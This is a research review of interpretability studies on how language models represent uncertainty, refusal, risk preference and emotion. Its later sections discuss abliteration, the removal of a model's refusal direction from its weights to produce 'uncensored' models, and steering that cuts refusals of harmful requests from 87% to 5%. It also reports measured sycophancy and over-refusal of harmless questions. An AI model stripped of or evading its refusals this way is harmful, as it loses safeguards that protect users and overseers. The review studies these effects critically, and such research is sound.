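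Suppressing the same 20 features on puzzles the model had answered correctly cut expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is certain by default, because many features active in both kinds of puzzle produce certainty. In their account, a small group of uncertainty features has to override that default, and the model is overconfident when the override is too weak.

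They also tested the uncertainty features on 70 questions about whether probable things could happen and 70 about improbable things. A second model rated how certain the answers sounded. On the probable questions, the features moved some answers from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain" but did not change the "very certain" ones, and higher strengths had no further effect. On the improbable questions, the effect grew with strength, and some answers became "very uncertain".

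So the features' effect depends on how plausible the event is, and some of the changes went beyond adding doubt words. When asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, the model originally answered that it was certainly possible, but after steering it called this "an unusual and impractical scenario". This is close to a lower estimate of the event's likelihood, but it isn't pessimism, because the test didn't distinguish bad outcomes from good ones.

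### Declining by default

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have the opposite default for questions about people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the model handles names it does and does not know. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and apologised that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names increase its activation.

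When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the known-answer features while the model read the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

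This account explains one kind of made-up answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-answer features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model lacked the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher without any suppression.

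Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. Their tracing method also gives satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The two defaults may not conflict. When the researchers gave Claude the start of a sentence about Batkin to complete outside the chat format, it guessed that he plays pickleball. Training as an assistant seems to have added a tendency to decline on top of an older tendency to guess. The pencil puzzles contain no names to recognise, so they may never have triggered the tendency to decline.

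Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted each as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they identified some features that were active almost only for known entities and others that were active almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. Boosting the main "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar entities, and even decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals.

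The ready-made autoencoders had learned their features from Gemma before its chat training, so the chat model evidently reuses an existing recognition signal. Boosting the "unknown" feature triggered an apology and also made later parts of the model attend less to the name. Those parts retrieve facts about the name by attending to it, so a refusal under this steering may partly reflect a real failure to recall. The steering vectors were very large, about twice the length of the activations themselves, so a general disturbance could also have contributed.

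The same features had much less influence on what the model reported about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted its answers only slightly. They also found a separate feature that predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73, on questions the model did not refuse. The signals for name recognition and likely error are therefore at least partly different.

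A model can say "I don't know" for reasons other than ignorance. A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports that asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" pathway, even on a question it could normally answer.

Safety refusal seems to work the other way round, with danger switching a refusal on rather than recognition switching one off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, and these promote refusal. The triggers are clearly different, though both could still contribute to the same decision.

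### Recall and truth

If recognition suppresses refusal, a model's internal states should give little warning of errors about subjects it knows well. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. Association errors draw on something the model has learned about the subject, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. The other kind is a guess, such as a wrong birthplace for someone the model knows nothing about.

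To tell association errors from other errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They classed an error as an association error if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were association errors. These were rare for obscure subjects but made up almost 30% of the errors about the most popular ones.

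Probes on Llama's activations separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.93, but the best result for association errors was 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its own answer separated association errors from correct answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. So a model can be wrong without any internal uncertainty to express, and even if its hedging matched its internal uncertainty perfectly, it would state these errors without hedging. Some of the similarity between association errors and correct answers follows from how the researchers defined the groups, but they also found it in other parts of the computation.

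Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to refuse one kind of error while continuing to answer 1,000 questions it had got right. They tested each version on new questions of both kinds:

| Trained to refuse | Guesses refused | Association errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 82% | 28% |
| Association errors | 23.5% | 33% |

Neither kind of training transferred well. The model trained on guesses refused 28% of association errors, but that figure overstates the transfer, because the model also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on association errors barely worked even on new examples of the same kind.

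This failure is consistent with a shared decision to refuse, because the model learned to refuse when it had a usable signal, and for association errors there was hardly any signal to learn from. But it means that training a model to be cautious where it is ignorant won't make it cautious where it is confidently mistaken.

### Hedging and safety refusal

An earlier study looked at doubt across factual questions and dangerous ones. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, proposed withholding a model's answer whenever its uncertainty was too high. They tested measures based on the probabilities of Llama 2's answers, including semantic entropy, and also simply counted hedge words. These are the AUROC figures for the chat models:

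| What the measure had to detect | Semantic entropy | Hedge words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, average of five question sets | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe answers, first set of attacks | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Unsafe answers, second set of attacks | 0.94 | 0.41 |

Semantic entropy helped identify both wrong and unsafe answers, while hedge words helped mainly with unanswerable questions. Withholding the 10% of answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability raised the share of safe answers from 92.5% to 99.4% on the second set of attacks.

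This internal uncertainty may be about whether to comply, rather than about the danger of the answer or the facts in it. On the same attacks, semantic entropy did not detect unsafe answers in a version of Llama 2 without safety training. In the safety-trained model, refusal probably remains likely even when an attack succeeds, which makes the harmful answer less probable. The absence of extra hedge words fits this explanation.

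As far as the published literature shows, no one has measured whether hedging and safety refusal share a direction. The closest comparisons, by Itai and colleagues, Son and colleagues, and Joad and colleagues, are all between kinds of refusal. A proper test would derive a hedging direction from a set of hedged answers that includes no refusals, then compare it with the safety-refusal direction in the same model.

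Existing results cannot fill the gap, even if hedging and knowledge refusal overlap heavily. If the hedging direction has cosine a with the knowledge direction, and the knowledge direction has cosine b with the safety direction, then the cosine between hedging and safety can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.19, as Itai and colleagues found, the range is −0.26 to 0.60, so hedging and safety refusal could be unrelated or even slightly opposed. If a stays at 0.9 but b is 0.75, a typical value in Son and colleagues' results, the range is 0.39 to 0.96, and the two directions would have to overlap substantially.

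## Steering choices under risk and outlook on the future

Steering can make a model gamble more or less, but a model that gambles less could have become either more risk-averse or more pessimistic. Most steering experiments so far have measured the model's choices without also asking it for a forecast, so they give good evidence that steering changes choices but much weaker evidence of why.

### Measuring a preference for risk

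The simplest test offers a gamble and a sure amount. One pair that Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used was an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. The gamble's expected value is

0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $3,200,

so a model that takes the sure amount gives up $200 on average. That choice shows only that the model values the gamble at less than $3,000. The certainty equivalent gives the actual figure. To find it, Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for the most it would pay, out of $100, to play a gamble.

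They also used a chain of repeated choices, which doesn't require the model to name a price. Every gamble in the chain paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. Gemma chose between two gambles. The researchers kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and asked again without showing any earlier choices. They did this 3,000 times. Suppose the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

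π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)),

where π is the strength of its preference for each gamble. The chain then visits gambles in proportion to π. If Gemma picked one gamble over another three times out of four, for example, the chain would visit the first three times as often. The visits therefore map the model's preferences over every mixture of the three payoffs.

### Words for caution and cautious choices

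Zhu and colleagues derived three steering directions. The first was the difference in activations between 20 words such as "risk", "danger" and "gamble" and 19 words such as "safety", "prudence" and "caution". For the other two, they asked Gemma how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They then fitted two linear regressions on those activations, one to predict the certainty equivalents and one to predict the chain's map of preferences, and used each regression's coefficients as a direction.

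They tested the directions on four choices. Besides the $4,000 gamble, Gemma could take a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5, and it faced both pairs again as losses. The direction built from words had little effect on Gemma's choices, even at the layer where it worked best. Adding either of the two directions fitted to Gemma's own answers made it gamble more, and subtracting either made it gamble less, as intended.

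So a model's representation of caution as a topic can differ from whatever makes it choose cautiously. This resembles what Zhao and colleagues found, that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. But the three directions aren't directly comparable, because the first came from single words and the other two from complete descriptions of gambles. The word lists also mix variability ("uncertainty", "chance") with harm ("danger", "accident"), and count "loss" as a risk word and "gain" as a safe one. A better direction for the same topic might have changed the model's choices.

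Some evidence suggests that it could. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, steered the same model with ready-made sparse autoencoder features, whose labels come from the kinds of text that activate them. They asked the model to split $100 between US government bonds and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and averaged 100 answers at each strength. These are the dollars it put into shares:

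| Feature | Strongly suppressed | Unsteered | Strongly boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | 47.50 | 38.45 | 29.55 |
| Wealth and success | 29.15 | 38.45 | 50.25 |
| Financial performance | 27.20 | 38.45 | 54.95 |

Boosting the financial risk feature also raised the share of answers that preferred a bond fund to a technology startup from 2% to 28%. A feature for risk as a topic can affect choices, at least when the topic is financial. However, the prompts gave no odds, so the feature may have raised the model's estimate of losses rather than its aversion to them. The feature for financial performance had the largest effect on the split between the two investments, which would make sense if the model's choices depended on the returns it predicted.

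#### Rating risks and choosing between them

Zhu and colleagues also asked Gemma to rate 150 everyday risks from 1 to 7, including bungee jumping, betting on horses and trusting a stranger with personal information. The directions fitted to choices between gambles also changed these ratings, as did the direction built from words. The word direction worked better than the direction fitted to certainty equivalents when steering towards risk aversion. It therefore affects how Gemma rates risks, although it barely affects which gambles Gemma takes.

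The layers where steering worked best also differed between the two tasks:

| Source of the direction | Best layer for choosing | Best layer for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 41 | 2 |
| Certainty equivalents | 39 | 28 |
| Chain of choices | 39 | 8 |

Zhu and colleagues compare this to how people perceive a situation before deciding what to do. If they are right, judging a risk and acting on it are separate stages, and an intervention could change one without changing the other.

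The late-layer results may reflect a preference for a letter rather than for risk. Gemma answered each choice with "A" or "B", and a push near the end of the model acts almost directly on the next word. In the sample prompt, the gamble is option A. If the researchers kept that order, a direction that merely favoured the letter A would appear to increase risk-taking. They compared the three directions with one another but not with random ones, which could have shown how easily any large push changes the letter.

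Zhu and colleagues' results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B raise the same doubt. It took the gamble every time before steering, and steering hardly changed this. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, which would explain why steering could not make the model gamble more, but steering towards risk aversion could still have made it gamble less. One possible explanation is that the model answers "A" regardless of which option is listed first. Its risk ratings, which do not depend on the order of two options, did respond to steering.

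The researchers also steered Gemma at its last layer while it completed sentences such as "I think riding a motorcycle". With the direction from the chain of choices, steering towards risk-seeking produced a completion that described riding as "a very exhilarating experience", while steering towards risk aversion produced "is not for everyone". The direction from certainty equivalents had the opposite effect in this example, as steering towards risk aversion produced a completion that described riding as "absolutely amazing".

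The moral tone of some completions also changed. Stealing a cable television connection was "not ethical" with steering one way and "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts with steering the other way. This may be because the researchers fitted the direction to Gemma's preferences among gambles, and any sensible model prefers gambles with better odds of winning. The direction probably represents, in part, how good an option seems, which is different from tolerance for risk.

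### A risk direction that also changes patience

If one direction governed caution in general, steering along it should also affect decisions that involve no lottery. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), tested two kinds of such decisions. They used contrasting prompts to draw risk-averse and risk-seeking answers from several models, then trained a probe on the activations. The probe gave a single direction that ordered the models' choices between lotteries, and steering slightly along it changed those choices.

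The same pushes changed how much the models discounted the future. A model that is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10%. Pushing the models towards risk-seeking lowered their discount rates, which means they became more patient, and pushing them towards risk aversion made them less patient. More risk-averse people, by contrast, tend to be more patient.

The models' pattern would make sense if they treated a delayed payment as one that might never arrive. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sparks of Rationality*. They steered Qwen3-8B towards fear and offered it $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and its written reasoning included "What if I can't get the money tomorrow?" This is only an anecdote, and the steered model soon lost track of what it had to decide. But if the explanation is right, the link between risk and patience comes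 partly from expecting that the later payment might not arrive, and guaranteeing that payment should weaken the link.

Leng and Nguyen also had the models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Steering along the risk axis only weakly affected how much the models kept, and the effect varied by model. Risk and patience are thus linked in these models, while sharing is largely separable from both.

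### Fear, anger and good cheer

Fearful people tend to take fewer risks, and angry people tend to take more. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same holds for Qwen3-4B, which reasoned in writing before each choice. Unsteered, it almost always took the option with the higher expected value. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt told it to act angry, it even took some gambles whose expected value was below the sure amount.

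Adding a fear or anger direction to the activations changed the model's choices in the same ways but less drastically, and it still gambled more often when the odds were better. When told to be afraid, the model calmly worked out in its reasoning what a frightened person would choose, but when steered towards fear, it wrote as if it were frightened.

Steering Qwen3-4B towards fear and towards anger changed its gambling in opposite ways, although both emotions are negative. Steering it towards sadness weakened its usual preference for a gamble with known 50% odds over one with unknown odds. If a single scale from bad mood to good mood controlled caution, all three emotions should have made the model more cautious.

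Language models seem to represent a scale from fear to optimism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations for each emotion to get a direction. These directions differed most along an axis from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of the variation among them.

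The researchers then asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read half of them. They rated the activities from these choices, using the Elo system from chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time against an equal rival, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

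These effects on preference are large, but the choices involved no odds or forecasts. They show that emotion directions can make an activity more or less appealing, but don't show that the directions can make a model optimistic. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text. They found no sign of a lasting mood in the activations, although the model can retrieve emotions from earlier in a conversation. A pessimistic disposition in Claude would therefore have to be something other than a constant signal of gloom.

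Chen and colleagues came closer to steering outlook itself. They asked Gemma-2-9B whether news about a company would bring a positive or negative return, and steered a feature for positive sentiment and appreciation. Without steering, the model predicted a positive return for 64.5% of the news. Strongly boosting the feature raised this to 77.2%, and strongly suppressing it lowered it to 56.0%.

Chen and colleagues knew how the shares had performed, so they could check whether the more negative forecasts were too pessimistic. They simulated a strategy that bought shares with positive forecasts and bet against those with negative ones, and computed its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability. The unsteered model's forecasts gave a ratio of 3.87. All three levels of negative steering raised it, to as much as 4.28, while the strongest positive steering lowered it to 2.71.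 The researchers concluded that the unsteered model had been too optimistic and that some negative steering corrected this.

All these tests measured choices, preferences or forecasts. They cannot show whether a model steered towards fear or gloom would also hedge more or refuse more requests, as we would expect if caution were a single disposition.

### Dislike of risk or gloomy belief

Tak and colleagues tried to separate two reasons for avoiding a gamble by fitting a formula to the model's choices. In the formula, a prize of x dollars has the value x^ρ. If ρ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the last, which makes the model risk-averse. A second function, w(p), gives the weight the model places on a stated chance p of winning. If w(p) is below p, the model treats a win as less likely than stated. Steering towards fear lowered both ρ and the weight on small and moderate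 chances.

But these may be two descriptions of the same change. Suppose a gamble pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The model's certainty equivalent S satisfies S^ρ = w(p) G^ρ, so

S = G × w(p)^(1/ρ).

A model that weights chances correctly and has ρ = 0.5 gives S = G p², and so does a model with ρ = 1 and w(p) = p². Both would value an even chance of $100 at $25, and we could not distinguish them by their certainty equivalents for this kind of gamble, whatever the odds or the prize.

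Asking for the model's forecast can separate the two explanations. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, used a task that makes this possible. In each round the model chooses between a bond that pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. A good stock pays $10 three times out of four and a bad one pays it once in four. The model isn't told which it has and must learn from the payoffs. If its probability that the stock is good is p, it should expect

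10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

dollars from the stock. That beats the bond only if p is above 0.8.

Now suppose the stock has paid $10 in both of the first two rounds. The correct probability that it is good is 0.9, so the stock is worth $4 on average. After a researcher steers the model, it chooses the bond. If the model reports a probability of 0.9, its belief is correct, and it has given up an average of $1 to avoid the risk. If it reports 0.7, the stock is worth only $2 by its estimate, so its pessimistic belief is enough to explain the choice, and even a risk-neutral model with that belief should choose the bond. The researcher could also tell the model that the probability is 0.9. A model that was only pessimistic, and accepted this figure, should switch to the stock, while a sufficiently risk-averse one should keep the bond.

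Zheng used the task to study how mood affects eight GPT models, with pictures instead of steering. Before each choice, the models described what an unrelated picture brought to mind. They chose the stock about 17 percentage points more often after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones, but the probabilities they reported hardly changed and stayed close to the correct ones. The pictures therefore seem to have changed the models' willingness to take a risk more than their beliefs.

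The order of the questions partly explains this contrast. The models normally reported a probability only after they had chosen and seen the payoff, when the picture was further back in the conversation. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, positive pictures had a small but statistically significant effect on the reported probability. A steering study should therefore keep the same steering in place for both questions and vary their order.

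Evidence from one steering experiment points towards belief. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, describe the damage in photographs of buildings after earthquakes and then judge whether each building was safe. Unsteered, the model flagged 27.0% of the unsafe buildings. Adding a fear direction, derived from emotional scenes that contained no structural damage, raised this to 75.7%. A happiness direction of matched size had no significant effect, which is further evidence against a single scale of mood.

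Zhou's figures imply that inducing fear also led the model to flag about 10 of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe, up from none, so it had not become better at recognising damage. Zhou concludes that fear made the model require less evidence to call a building unsafe.

A lower requirement for flagging a building could still come from either pessimism or a dislike of risk. If missing an unsafe building is four times as bad as a false alarm, an inspector should flag every building with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. The inspector will flag more buildings if each one seems likelier to be unsafe, or if missing one seems worse, because that lowers the 20% cut-off. But Zhou found that steering only the first stage, where the model describes what it sees, produced 94.4% of the effect. Fear apparently made the model describe the buildings as more dangerous, and the model then judged them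 from that description without steering, which looks more like pessimism than a dislike of risk.

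## How removing refusal changes unrelated decisions

Some people remove the refusal direction from the weights of open models, a procedure they call abliteration, and publish the results as "uncensored" models. These models can be used to test whether refusal is tied to other kinds of caution. If the original model never refuses a task, any consistent change in the edited model's answers is a side effect of the edit.

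An experiment from July 2026 applied this test to stock market calls and found that the edited version was more optimistic than the original in both model families it covered. It is the most direct published test of whether an intervention on refusal changes a model's outlook. It is much less clear that refusal and outlook share a mechanism, because the experiment did not check whether an unrelated edit would also have made the models more optimistic.

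### Calls on Warsaw shares

The researcher had models predict whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would go up or down in each of 18 weeks. The models were Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, each in an original and an edited version. Every model made each call five times, which gives

60 × 18 × 5 × 4 = 21,600

decisions. The original models made half of these and refused none.

Each model played a manager who read analysts' briefs and debate transcripts before deciding. The researcher saved these texts and gave them, with identical instructions, to both versions of each model. The same publisher had edited both models.

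Share prices tend to move together, so the 300 calls a model makes in one week are far from independent. The researcher allowed for this with a bootstrap that resampled whole weeks. It repeatedly draws 18 weeks at random from the original 18, with duplicates allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much a finding depends on which weeks were in the data.

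| Effect of the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of up-calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Doubt words per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Up-calls rose by about 660 out of 5,400 for Gemma and 400 for Qwen. The researcher had preregistered this prediction, recording it and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It was the only preregistered prediction that the results confirmed, and another failed. The finding about doubt words is less secure because it was exploratory, and a researcher who examines many measures will find some differences by chance. It did, however, appear in both model families.

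Both versions were given the same market, so a rising market cannot explain the extra optimism. The gap in optimism also appeared when prices fell. In rising weeks it was 13.8 points for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen, and in falling weeks it was 9.0 for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The gap was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each family.

The extra optimism did not reflect better judgement. None of the four models beat a strategy of simply buying the shares and holding them. Edited Gemma did seem to earn more than the original, with an average return of 0.57% in rising weeks and −0.61% in falling ones, against −0.04% and 0.05% for the original. The optimism figures imply that about 12 of the 18 weeks were rising ones, so the edited model averaged roughly

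(12 × 0.57 − 6 × 0.61) / 18 = 0.18%

a week. With equal numbers of rising and falling weeks, it would have lost 0.02%. It earned more only because it bet on rises while the market was mostly rising.

The extra up-calls could come from less pessimism or less risk aversion, since a manager may call a share down just because they dislike the risk of a loss. The size of the shift also doesn't show whether the original models were pessimistic.

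### Doubt in words, numbers and choices

The researcher also had the models criticise their own decisions, and counted words that express uncertainty. The frequency of these words fell by about a quarter in the edited Gemma and almost two-thirds in the edited Qwen. The edited models also justified themselves at greater length, which could lower the frequency of these words without removing any. But length alone would explain Qwen's drop only if its self-criticism had become 2.7 times as long. It is harder to rule out that the models expressed the same caution in different words, because concessive words such as "although" became more common. For example, a model that replaces "this might fail" with "although this has risks" may be no less cautious.

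Changes in stated confidence did not match changes in the use of doubt words. Confidence rose in Qwen and fell slightly in Gemma, and the researcher regards this difference in direction as the study's main surprise. The two models' confidence intervals do not overlap, so the models did respond differently. But Gemma's change was less than a tenth the size of Qwen's, so it may be more accurate to say that confidence rose in Qwen and barely changed in Gemma.

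The edited models were as decisive as the originals. In all four models, the five attempts at a call disagreed in only 5% to 9% of cases. These close decisions made up at most 9% of Gemma's cases, but the edit raised its share of up-calls by 12.2 points. The edit must therefore have reversed some calls that the original had made the same way all five times.

### Two false leads

In a pilot, the edited model used fewer doubt words and no longer gave low confidence ratings, but different tools had compressed the two models to save memory. In uncompressed models, the edit still reduced doubt words, but Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly. The pilot models also gave different answers across five attempts in 45% of cases. The researcher attributes much of this disagreement to the compression and to the pilot's more complicated prompt.

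The second problem arose in the main experiment. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages into the text a model reads, and this template garbled the instructions. The researcher found the fault by comparing the text with the recorded token counts, then discarded that model's results and reran the model.

Either error could have looked like an effect of removing refusal. Other comparisons of original and edited models can have the same errors, especially when the researchers did not prepare both versions themselves.

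### Could refusal and pessimism share a mechanism?

Removing refusal made Qwen more optimistic, less inclined to hedge, and more confident, as it should if caution were one disposition. Gemma also became more optimistic and less inclined to hedge, but its confidence did not rise. Optimism rose more in Gemma, while confidence and the use of doubt words changed more in Qwen. A single disposition could produce these results only if each behaviour's sensitivity to it differed between the two models.

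The refusal direction could still be directly responsible for the changes. That the original models never refused does not mean that the direction was inactive, because a prompt can raise a model's refusal score without taking it over the threshold. Suppose later layers compute a confidence score w·h from the activations h. Removing the refusal direction r changes the score to

w·h − (h·r)(w·r).

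The change in confidence depends on how far the prompt moves the activations along r and how strongly r affects the confidence score. If these two factors have the same sign, confidence falls, and if they have opposite signs, it rises. The same edit can therefore raise confidence in one model and lower it in another. If the refusal direction represented general caution, it would contribute to confidence in the same way in both models, and the reversal rules this out.

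The researcher proposes measuring how the refusal direction relates to an optimism direction in each model. A simpler check would use only the original models. If a weak refusal signal makes a model more pessimistic, its activations should lie further along the refusal direction before it predicts a fall than before it predicts a rise.

### Could the edited models just be more agreeable?

Refusing a request disappoints the user, so an edit that removes refusal might also make a model more agreeable, and therefore more optimistic. The researcher accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish optimism about shares from a general shift towards positivity or agreeableness.

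Some evidence suggests that refusal and agreeableness are linked. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered models along an axis from calm to excited. Steering towards excitement cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5% and increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering towards calm raised refusals of harmless questions from 20% to 86%. Steering in random directions had no systematic effect. Steering from unpleasant to pleasant changed refusal less consistently, which weakens the idea that general cheerfulness replaces refusal. Sun and colleagues suggest that vocabulary explains the link, because words such as "sorry" and "can't" lie in a different part of the emotional space from "sure".

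The link is weak in the opposite direction. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, found a way to limit how much sycophancy three Qwen models picked up from sycophantic training examples. Compared with ordinary training on the same examples, the method reduced the largest model's sycophancy by 62% but raised its refusals of harmful requests by only 2.1%. The smallest model's refusals fell. The method helped more when the user pressed the model to comply, raising the largest model's refusals by 41%.

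The Warsaw task had no user pressing for a particular answer. An agreeable manager might still side with the analysts, but it should then also make more down-calls where the briefs were pessimistic. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened because the researcher released the decisions but not the briefs, which came from a private system.

The role given to the model may also matter. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared AI and human replies to the same investors' posts on Reddit. The AI replies were more bullish, and telling the model to respond as a professional investor narrowed the gap without closing it. The Warsaw experiment used only one role, so its effect might be larger or smaller for a model chatting with an investor.

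More narrowly, the edit may weaken a habit of saying no. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on research in which models given everyday dilemmas showed an exaggerated tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports something similar in tests of whether models can tell when a researcher has added a concept, such as bread, to their activations. Gemma 3 27B reported an added concept in 10.8% of trials, and in 63.8% after the researchers removed its refusal direction. The researchers suspect that refusal training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

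False alarms, where the model reported a concept that nobody had added, rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The edited model was not just saying yes to everything, because that would have raised false alarms about as much as correct reports. When the models predict share prices, a "down" call resembles a "no" but is not the same. Asking them which shares to bet against would help separate the two, because agreeing to a bet would then mean predicting a fall.

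### Would any edit have done the same?

The third explanation is that editing the weights damages the model generally. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing refusal from four models lowered their scores on most tests of harmless reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. The Warsaw researcher rejects this explanation because the edited models always produced valid output and Qwen's scores on the experiment's checks of basic ability did not change. The researcher also argues that damage ought to produce noise instead of a consistent shift.

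The first two points rule out a badly broken model. They are weaker evidence against subtle damage, because following a format requires little judgement and no model showed any skill at the task that it could have lost. The argument about noise is weaker still. An edit to the weights affects every run in the same way, so even an arbitrary edit could make a model consistently more or less optimistic. A gap in 16 of 18 weeks shows that the shift is real, but not that it is related to refusal. If arbitrary edits were equally likely to shift a model in either direction, two models would both become more optimistic one time in four.

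The experiment needs a third version of each model, edited along a direction unrelated to refusal. This edit must change the activations as much as removing the refusal direction does, because removing a random direction usually changes them very little. If the third version were just as optimistic, the result would provide little evidence about refusal.

Controls that use random directions or features sometimes change the conclusion. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that, in most cases, removing a random direction also reduced the ability they were studying. In the work on sycophancy, training with random features could match the gains in refusal.

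*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering effects with those of eight random directions of equal size. Directions derived from instructions about how to do the task changed both the risks that models took and how they described their attitude to risk. The researchers then removed the part of each direction that reflected the wording of the instructions. About 60% of the effect on self-descriptions remained, but the effect on choices fell to about an eighth of its original size and could no longer be distinguished from the effects of random directions. Directions derived from the models' own choices kept about 70% of their effect on behaviour.

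That study used steering, so its results may not carry over to edited weights. But it shows that an intervention can change how a model talks about risk without changing the risks it takes. The decline in doubt words and the rise in up-calls may likewise be separate effects, so each needs its own comparison with an unrelated edit.

### Side effects outside finance

No one seems to have published a replication of the Warsaw experiment. The closest thing to a non-financial version is a forum post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw popular but false answers. Original and edited versions of three models answered 790 questions in their own words, and other models judged whether each answer contained a falsehood.

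| Model | False answers, original | False answers, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma | 31.5% | 30.8% |

The increases in Qwen and Llama were statistically significant. The author had preregistered the analysis and predicted that Gemma would not change, because an earlier multiple-choice test had shown no effect on it. After the edit, a probe could separate true from false statements in Qwen's activations about as well as before, which suggests that the model kept its knowledge but became more prone to asserting falsehoods. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the edited version confidently named one.

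This looks like a loss of caution about facts, although in Aaliyan's experiment, ablating the safety direction left Llama's knowledge refusals intact. Both results could hold if models still decline questions about things they do not recognise but give details more freely when they do answer. The evidence is thin. The author edited each model only once, the judges did not always agree with human labels, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

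Gemma's result also limits how far the post supports the Warsaw findings. Gemma became more optimistic about shares than Qwen did, yet an older and smaller Gemma became no more likely to assert falsehoods. The difference could come from the model versions or the edits. It could also mean that removing refusal affects optimism and care about facts separately.

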